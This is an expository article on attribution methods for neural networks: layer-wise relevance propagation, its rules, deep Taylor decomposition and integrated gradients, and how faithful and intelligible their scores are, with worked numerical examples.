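# Attribution methods for neural networks: how they work, how faithful they are, and whether people can understand them

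## What an attribution is, and what faithful and intelligible mean

An attribution method explains one output of a machine learning model by giving each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed to that output. A feature is a single part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a column in a table of patient records. The scores for one prediction together are called an attribution. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution gives every pixel a positive, negative or zero score, and a reader can use the scores to see which parts of the picture led to the label.

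People need attributions because nobody can work out a neural network's reasoning by reading its weights, which may number in the millions. Developers use attributions to look for faults. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, examined a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They also worked on a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where a specialist might want to know which spots on the retina led to a borderline grade.

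Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, and four from 2015 to 2017 remain central to the literature. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. A Stanford group that worked on DNA sequences published an early version of DeepLIFT in *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) and a fuller one in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, then at Google, designed integrated gradients around properties they thought every attribution should have and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), at the University of Washington, introduced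 SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They brought six existing methods under one definition and used results from game theory to show that only one way of scoring within that definition has three properties they wanted.

### From features to a score

A neural network is a function that takes a list of features x = (x1, …, xn) and returns one or more numbers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU with a negative input is "off". Most of the difficulties below come from units that switch on or off between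 one input and another.

A classifier produces one raw score per class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. Attribution methods usually explain the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues show why in their 2017 paper. In their example, the logit is x1 + x2, and both features start at 0, where the probability is 0.5. If x1 is 50 and x2 stays at 0, the probability rises to almost exactly 1, and x1 receives the whole increase of 0.5 as its score. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, but each feature receives 0.25. The score of x1 has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Explaining the logit instead would give x1 scores of 50 and then 100.

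People mostly view attributions as heatmaps, which show the scores as colours over the image or text. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual scheme, in which red marks features that raise the output and blue marks features that lower it. In an image classifier, red pixels are evidence that the object is there and blue pixels are evidence against it.

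### The linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so hardly anyone disputes that each feature contributes its weight times its value. Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts a person's capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000, which add up to the predicted total of $115,000.

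The weights on their own are the gradient of this model, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second, even though the first produced most of the money. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things and are easy to confuse when all one has is a heatmap.

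Weight times value also depends on an unstated choice of comparison. The $105,000 is what the first investment added compared with investing nothing. If the average customer puts in $80,000, the contribution compared with that customer is 1.05 × $20,000 = $21,000. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing present", to compare the prediction against. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture for image models. It is hard to decide what should count as an absent feature, and different choices give different scores.

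With a baseline x′ in hand, one can state the property that most of these methods aim for. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness fixes the total of the scores but does not determine how to divide it among the features. Wang and colleagues point out that this is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many sets of scores satisfy it, including some unreasonable ones. For example, a linear model with a zero baseline and two terms that come to +3 and −2 has an output of 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 also add up to 1, but they give the second feature a positive score even though it pulls the output down. Bach and colleagues constructed a rule that produces this kind of result, by dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, to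 show that a correct total is not enough.

### Why the gradient is not enough

A network has no single weight per feature, but it has a gradient at every input except the exact points where a ReLU switches. Close to a given input, the network behaves much like a linear model whose weights are that gradient, so the gradient can be used as the weights. Early heatmaps, called saliency maps, plotted the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel, which hides whether the pixel counts for or against the class. Multiplying the signed gradient by the feature's value gives gradient × input, the direct counterpart of weight times value. It estimates how much the output would change if the feature went to zero, so it implicitly uses zero as the baseline.

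Sundararajan and colleagues show what goes wrong with a network of one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At the baseline x = 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the output is 0. The output rises with x until x reaches 1, where the ReLU returns 0, and then stays at 1. At the input x = 2, the output has therefore risen from 0 to 1, and the only feature must be responsible for all of that change. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0, and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods give the feature no credit, a problem researchers call saturation.

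Removing features one at a time does not avoid this problem. The 2017 DeepLIFT paper gives a two-input example equivalent to 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1, 1) the output is 1. If either input is set to 0, the output is still 1, because the other input alone keeps the ReLU at 0. Both features therefore look useless, even though removing them together would reduce the output to 0.

Gradient × input can also give a feature far too much credit. For example, ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 until x passes 10. At x = 11, the output and the gradient are both 1, so the feature's score is 11. At x = 9, the score is 0. Between x = 9 and x = 11, the output rises gradually from 0 to 1, but the score jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes 10.

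How much this matters in practice depends on the network. When Shrikumar and colleagues erased pixels from handwritten digits to turn one digit into another, gradient × input picked pixels about as well as integrated gradients did, and they concluded that these failures are not common on that data. But in their 2016 experiments on simulated DNA, where the network had to detect two patterns occurring together, gradient × input missed one of the two in the sequence they display. Gradient × input also has some theoretical support. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any attribution satisfying completeness and two other common requirements stays close to gradient × input if the model is smooth enough, so the failures are concentrated where the function bends.

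When the function is nonlinear, attribution methods give different results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features and 0 no relation. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that which of two attributions is correct usually depends on which assumptions one prefers. That is probably right about the mathematics, but a user with two heatmaps still has a decision to make, so we need criteria for what a good attribution should do.

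### Faithful, plausible, intelligible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often treated as one quality. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which for a heatmap mostly means how closely it matches the parts of the input they would have marked themselves.

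An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the classifier decided. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and trusts its explanation. They also conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

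More recent experiments suggest the same. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training a model to make its attributions more plausible to people. Some of them worked, but more plausible attributions did not imply that the model relied less on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data.

Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but implausible. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) retells a well-known medical example. A model predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying by adding up separate terms for single features and pairs of features. Because the model only added these terms, each one showed exactly what its feature or pair contributed. The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, which would seem absurd to a doctor because asthma is a lung disease and should make pneumonia more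 dangerous. The asthma patients in the data had probably received prompt and aggressive treatment, so the model would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not yet been treated. An explanation adjusted to agree with medical opinion would have hidden this problem.

Intelligibility is separate from faithfulness. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Similarly, an attribution is intelligible to the degree that people can use its scores to understand, predict or correct the model. A perfectly faithful explanation can still be unintelligible. Lundberg and Lee observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a deep network cannot serve as its own explanation because it is too hard to understand. A printout of all its weights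 would be complete but would not help anyone understand it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes another possible case, in which one network turns another's internal state into text and a third recovers the state from that text. The text could contain all the information the third network needs, but in a code that no human can read.

Short, readable explanations can also fail. In the saturation example, a complete attribution at x = 2 gives x a score of 1, which correctly accounts for the output's rise from 0 to 1. But a reader may well conclude that lowering x a little would lower the output a little, when in fact the output is still 1 at x = 1.5. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, which correctly predicts that the output won't change but does not show that x matters at all.

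Faithfulness is also harder to assess than its definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a thorough search will find a counterexample to any method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful. But measures of faithfulness do not always agree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Jacovi and Goldberg also say that the idea of a faithful heatmap assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, though they do not necessarily endorse this assumption.

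### One function for all four methods

The simple function min(x1, x2), which outputs the smaller of two numbers, breaks that assumption. Sundararajan and colleagues use it with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete attribution divides a total of 1 between x1 and x2.

Raising x1 to 1 while x2 stays at 0 leaves the output at 0, and so does raising x2 to 3 while x1 stays at 0. A complete attribution could give each feature half the credit, because neither changes the output alone. It could also give x1 all the credit, because x1 is the smaller number and sets the output, while raising x2 from 3 to 30 would have no effect.

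For non-negative inputs, two different networks compute this function:

- Network A: x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)
- Network B: x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1)

At (1, 3), the ReLU in network A receives −2 and is off, so the output is 1 − 0 = 1. The ReLU in network B receives 2 and is on, so the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The two networks give the same output for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan hold that two such networks must receive the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness rely on a similar idea, that models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way, but they list it as an assumption and leave open whether it is true. Network A starts from x1 and subtracts any excess over x2, while network B starts from x2 and subtracts any excess over x1. If faithfulness means reflecting the steps a model takes, it is not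 obvious that both networks should receive the same attributions.

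## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's output among its input features by working backwards through the layers, using the weights and the value of every neuron. Because LRP follows the network's internal steps, it can give the same feature different scores in networks A and B, which compute the same function in different ways.

The relevance of a neuron is its share of the output. Bach and colleagues start with the output neuron, whose relevance is the output itself. If a classifier gives a photograph a score of 6 for "cat", the output neuron has a relevance of 6. Their method divides this among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, until all of the relevance has reached the pixels. The amount that reaches a pixel is the pixel's score.

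Each neuron divides its relevance in proportion to what its inputs contributed. During prediction, neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ to neuron j, where xᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. These contributions add up to a total zⱼ, which then goes through the ReLU. On the way back, neuron j sends neuron i a message:

m(j→i) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

For example, suppose a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 4, 1 and −2, which total 3. It sends back relevance of 8, 2 and −4 to those inputs. The third input receives negative relevance because its contribution had the opposite sign to the total. If a neuron feeds into several neurons above it, its relevance is the sum of the relevance they send back to it.

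The messages from each neuron add up to that neuron's relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

F(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ⁽¹⁾

Relevance conservation makes the feature scores add up to the output, which is the same as completeness when the output at the baseline is 0. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. They also found LRP fast, because it needs only one backward pass through the network. On the image classifier VGG-16, they produced 204 explanations per second with LRP and 5.8 with integrated gradients.

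### Many solutions to the same constraints

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and not as one algorithm. Any way of sending messages counts as LRP if it conserves relevance at each neuron and from layer to layer. This leaves room for bad solutions, such as the rule described earlier that divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each feature's term tᵢ:

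Rᵢ = F(x) × |tᵢ| / (|t1| + … + |tn|)

This rule conserves relevance, but it gives every feature the same sign as the output, so a heatmap could never show evidence against a class the model accepted. Bach and colleagues prefer to give each feature its own term plus an equal share of the model's bias b, Rᵢ = tᵢ + b/n. With terms of 3 and −2 and a bias of 1, the scores are 3.5 and −1.5, which add up to the output of 2.

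They suggest that further constraints could narrow the choice of rule, such as requiring that an input with a larger contribution receive at least as much relevance. Even then, the exact scores would not be fully determined, and they leave the choice to the user.

### The propagation rules

The message formula above is the basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0. It has two weaknesses. First, the total zⱼ usually includes a bias, which absorbs its share of the relevance, so the rule conserves relevance exactly only in networks without biases. Second, the messages can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 that received contributions of 10 and −9.9 sends back messages of 100 and −99.

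Other rules limit this effect. The table shows how each one divides a relevance of 1 when the contributions are 10 and −9. The sign ⁺ means that only positive contributions count, and ⁻ means that only negative ones do.

| Rule | Share of Rⱼ sent to neuron i | To the input that contributed 10 | To the input that contributed −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | 10 | −9 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) | 5 | −4.5 |
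| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ | 2 | −1 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γzⱼ⁺) | 3.57 | −2.57 |
| Positive-only | zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ | 1 | 0 |

The epsilon rule moves the denominator away from zero by adding ε to a positive total or subtracting it from a negative one. This stabilises the scores, but ε absorbs some of the relevance. In the table, the two messages add up to only 0.5, and a very large ε would absorb almost all the relevance.

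The alpha-beta rule avoids this loss by handling positive and negative contributions separately, and it lets the user choose how much the negative evidence counts. Bach and colleagues require α + β = 1. Later papers, such as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), put a minus sign in front of β and require α − β = 1, so the setting in the table appears there as α = 2, β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, in which only positive contributions receive relevance.

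The gamma rule favours positive contributions without ignoring negative ones. It is the same as the basic rule when γ is 0 and approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

### The first experiments

Bach and colleagues tested the method on several image classifiers, mostly by looking at the heatmaps. Their classifiers for the PASCAL VOC photographs were an older type of model that counts small visual patterns, not neural networks. Faces and hands scored high for "person", and blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane". In a cat picture, wood and plaster with a fur-like texture also scored high.

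On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they explained the predictions of a network that was 99.2% accurate. The blank gap at the top of a 4 received strong positive scores, since closing the gap would turn the digit into a 9. They then inverted pixels one at a time, from the highest score down. The output for the correct digit fell quickly, and 3s began to look like 8s. The output fell much more slowly when they started with pixels that had scores near zero. This early deletion test gave some evidence of faithfulness that the heatmaps alone could not. They warned that digits favour the method somewhat, because people and classifiers may rely on more similar cues in digits than in photographs.

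They also applied the method to a pretrained network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. A rooster's comb scored high, while the busy wallpaper behind a table lamp scored low, so the method was not just detecting edges. For a tabby cat, both the fur and the road under the cat scored high. Nobody can tell by looking at the heatmap whether the network really used the road, which had a similar colour and texture to the fur, or the heatmap was wrong.

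The heatmaps also varied with the choice of rule. The epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 gave the finest detail and the largest number of negative scores, while ε = 100 gave a coarser heatmap with fewer negative scores. The alpha-beta rule gave mostly positive scores. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap other than by looking at it, and offered pixel inversion as a starting point.

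### Why practitioners mix rules

A rule that works on one network may not work on another. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) tested the alpha-beta rule, with the setting in the table, on two ImageNet networks. It reports that the rule performed well on CaffeNet but tended to highlight too few pixels on GoogleNet.

Layers within a network differ too. The lower layers of an image classifier are usually convolutional, so they detect the same small patterns all over the picture. The top layers are often fully connected, so each neuron receives input from the whole layer below. Samek and colleagues recommend the gamma rule for the lower convolutional layers, where they consider its emphasis on positive contributions more robust. They recommend the basic or epsilon rule for other layers. Julia-XAI's software documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*,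 gives similar advice. Sarpong and Commey assign the gamma rule to the upper layers instead, though they agree that a mixture of rules is more faithful in practice than any single rule.

In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) used such a mixture on a network that detects tumours in microscope images. They applied the epsilon rule to the fully connected layer and the positive-only rule to the convolutional layers. High scores fell mainly on cell nuclei and the material around them, and matched a pathologist's markings of cancer cells much better than random heatmaps did.

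Another reason to mix rules is that using the positive-only rule in every layer can produce almost the same heatmap for every class. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that using the basic rule in the fully connected layers avoids this. Language models need further rules for their attention layers, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) compares several versions on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.

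This flexibility makes it hard to know whether a given mixture of rules is right. According to *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2023), researchers have barely studied how to find the best settings. In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues advise inspecting the network's layers and asking the user "what kind of explanation is most understandable". Sixt and Landgraf criticise this advice. It is reasonable for making a heatmap intelligible, but choosing rules by how the results look favours plausible explanations and may not make the scores more faithful.

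### The basic rule and gradient × input

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point this out even though the rule never mentions gradients. The reason is a cancellation. Suppose that each neuron j in some layer has relevance xⱼ × gⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value and whose gradient is 1. If neuron j is on, its value xⱼ equals its total zⱼ, so the message becomes:

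m(j→i) = (xᵢ × wᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × zⱼ × gⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ × gⱼ

Inactive neurons have zero relevance, so they contribute nothing. Adding up the messages from the active neurons gives xᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ × gⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. The same step applies to every layer down to the features. With a small ε, the epsilon rule gives almost the same result.

The basic rule therefore has the same problem with saturation as gradient × input. In the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU is off and contributes nothing to the output of 1. All the relevance goes to the bias of 1, and x gets a score of 0. The other rules in the table also give 0, because they too divide relevance in proportion to contribution. Bach and colleagues let the user distribute the bias's relevance among the inputs. The input scores then add up to the output, but with several features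 the network does not determine how to split the bias's share.

The equivalence also weakens one common argument for LRP. In deep ReLU networks, the gradient can change sharply between nearly identical inputs. In Samek and colleagues' example, which uses video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, the gradient fluctuates much more than the network's score for "barbell". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that LRP avoids this problem because it does not rely on gradients. That cannot be true of the basic rule in a ReLU network, where the scores are the gradient times the input. The argument is more plausible for the gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues show to be a smoothed version of the gradient calculation.

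### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether there was a mathematical reason to send messages in proportion to contributions. Deep Taylor decomposition was the later answer. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a linear function. If the chosen point is a root point x̃, where the output is 0, the expansion divides the output among the features:

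F(x) ≈ Σᵢ (gradient for feature i at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A good root point for a whole network is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original image, in which case the differences between them explain very little. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. It treats the neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, finds a root point for that neuron, and uses the terms of the expansion as messages to the layer below.

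A single neuron, ReLU(x1 − x2), shows how the choice of root point leads to different rules. At the input (3, 1) its value is 2, and the neuron reaches 0 wherever x1 and x2 are equal:

- The root point (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and −1, as in the basic rule.
- The root point (1, 1) gives scores of 2 and 0, as in the positive-only rule. One reaches it by lowering only the input with a positive weight.
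- The root point (2, 2) is the closest to the input and gives scores of 1 and 1. It corresponds to another rule, which divides relevance by the squares of the weights.

All three pairs add up to 2, and each expansion is exact. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that applying the positive-only rule throughout a ReLU network amounts to repeating this kind of expansion layer by layer. The theory explains where the rules come from but does not determine which root point to use.

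Sixt and Landgraf found more serious problems when they examined the theory for whole networks. A ReLU network is linear only within small regions of its input space, and the expansion is valid only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They tested four rules on a three-layer network with random weights and 1,000 random inputs, and every rule placed some root points outside the input's region. The network was small and untrained, but one counterexample shows that the theory does not guarantee a valid expansion. Deeper networks can also have far more regions.

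They also proved that if the root points stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the method reduces to a form of gradient × input. If the root points move with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any set of scores. Deriving an LRP rule from deep Taylor decomposition is therefore not evidence that the rule's scores are faithful, although this doesn't prove that LRP heatmaps are wrong.

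### The same function with different scores

The min example shows how much the rule matters. At the input (1, 3), networks A and B both output 1.

In network A, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU is off. The output neuron receives 1 from x1 and nothing from the ReLU, so x1 gets all the relevance and the scores are (1, 0).

In network B, x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), the ReLU has a value of 2. The output neuron receives 3 from x2 and −2 from the ReLU, so the basic rule assigns them relevances of 3 and −2. The ReLU received 3 from x2 and −1 from x1, so the rule divides its −2 into −3 for x2 and +1 for x1. In total, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 3 − 3 = 0, so the scores are again (1, 0).

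The positive-only rule gives a different answer for network B. The only positive contribution to the output comes from x2, so x2 gets all the relevance and the ReLU gets none. The gamma rule falls in between:

| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | (1, 0) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Positive-only | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

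The gamma and positive-only rules therefore fail implementation invariance. The positive-only rule assigns all the relevance to x1 in network A and to x2 in network B. The basic rule passes because it gives gradient × input, which depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it.

Even the basic rule can give equivalent networks different scores if the total zⱼ leaves out the bias. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of two equivalent networks, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)), at the input (3, 1). If zⱼ includes the bias, the basic rule gives (3, −1) for both. If zⱼ leaves it out, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second.

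Sundararajan and colleagues consider such differences a fundamental weakness. Training could produce either version of a network depending on its random starting weights, and they think this should not change the explanation. Canonization is a partial remedy that rewrites a network into a standard form with the same outputs before applying the rules. For example, it can merge a separate normalisation layer into the layer next to it, but it would not turn network A into network B.

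Defenders of LRP can reply that an explanation may legitimately depend on how a network computes its output. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes propagation methods as deliberately using a model's internal structure. On this view, the two networks may deserve different scores because they take different steps.

This reply seems right in principle, but it does not justify the positive-only scores for network B. The network starts with 3 and subtracts 2, but the rule ignores the subtraction, so a score of (0, 1) leaves out half of the computation it is supposed to reflect. The score is also a poor guide to the network's behaviour, because lowering x2 from 3 to 2 leaves the output at 1, while lowering x1 from 1 to 0 reduces it to 0.

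## Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients scores features using only the network's gradients, so like gradient × input it gives networks A and B the same scores for the min example. To avoid the problem with saturation, Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by how much each feature changed:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

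The number α marks the position on the line. At α = 0 the network receives the baseline, at α = 1 it receives the actual input, and at α = 0.5 it receives the point halfway between them. With a black baseline, the inputs along the line are copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i, and the integral is its average over the line.

In the saturation example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole rise in the output, even though the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

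The average also prevents the opposite error, a score that is too large. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 11, gradient × input gave a score of 11 for an output of 1. From a baseline of 0, the gradient is 0 for the first ten elevenths of the line and 1 for the rest, so the integrated gradient is 11 × 1/11 = 1.

For min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the points on the line are (α, 3α). After the baseline, x1 is always smaller than x2, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. The scores are (1 × 1, 3 × 0) = (1, 0).

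### Computing the integral

For a real network, one replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each point needs one gradient calculation, which every deep learning library provides. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

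Users can check the sum against completeness. If the scores do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), the sum needs more points. In the saturation example, five points give a score of 0.8 instead of 1, and 101 points give 0.99. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in completeness equals the numerical error in the total.

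However, a small gap does not guarantee that each score is accurate. If one score is 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, the total is still right. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) therefore checked both the gap and the individual scores. It used a similar integral to divide an output among 16,384 routes through a network. With 64 points, the errors for single routes were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical route's contribution.

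Language models can need more points. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for a Qwen model. Averaging over several baselines requires even more gradient evaluations. One calculation in *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines and took 73,216 evaluations.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with six properties, which they call axioms:

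| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores |
| Dummy | A feature that the function does not depend on gets a score of 0 |
| Linearity | The scores for a × F + b × G are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G |
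| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and both have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get the same score |

Most of these are easy to verify for integrated gradients. A feature that the function ignores has a gradient of 0 everywhere, so its average gradient is 0. The gradient of a weighted sum of two functions is the weighted sum of their gradients, and averaging preserves this. Two interchangeable features with equal values stay equal along the straight line, so their gradients are equal at every point on it.

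Completeness takes a little more work. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change combines the effects of all the features:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that adding up a rate of change over an interval gives the total change:

∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrating each term of the sum separately gives the integrated gradients, so they add up to F(x) − F(x′). This implies sensitivity. A feature with the same value in x and x′ scores 0 because xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so if only one feature differs, its score is all of F(x) − F(x′).

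Completeness lets users add scores together and read the result as a share of the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, several atoms in a molecule had identical scores even though their neighbours differed. This led the researchers to find a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined information about atoms with information about pairs.

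The proof of completeness has a gap when the network contains ReLUs, because the gradient does not exist at the points where they switch. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. For example, Cantor's staircase rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its gradient is 0 almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by adding two conditions. The function's steepness must be limited, which is true of ordinary networks, and the gradient must exist at almost every point on the line itself.

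The second condition can fail on simple inputs. If the input to min is (1, 1), the whole line from (0, 0) lies where x1 = x2, and min has no gradient there. Software usually treats the gradient of a ReLU at its switching point as 0, so the scores would depend on the implementation, with (1, 0) for network A and (0, 1) for network B.

### Why the straight line

A straight line is only one way to get from the baseline to the input. Any path γ between them gives its own attribution:

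Aᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at time t, and γᵢ′(t) is how fast it changes. Methods of this form are called path methods, and they all satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance.

The choice of path can reverse the result. In the min example, raising x2 to 3 and then x1 to 1 gives scores of (1, 0), because the output stays at 0 during the first step and rises to 1 during the second. Raising x1 first gives (0, 1). Averaging the two orders gives the Shapley value, (0.5, 0.5), on which SHAP is based. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) "seems somewhat subjective".

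"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argued for integrated gradients by first claiming that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It then claimed that integrated gradients, which uses a straight-line path, is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate the second step with the function x1 × x2, baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). In a plot of the path inside the unit square, the score of x1 is the area below the path and the score of x2 is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each feature gets 0.5. The curve x2 = x1² gives x1 a score of 1/3 and x2 a score of 2/3, even though the two features are interchangeable.

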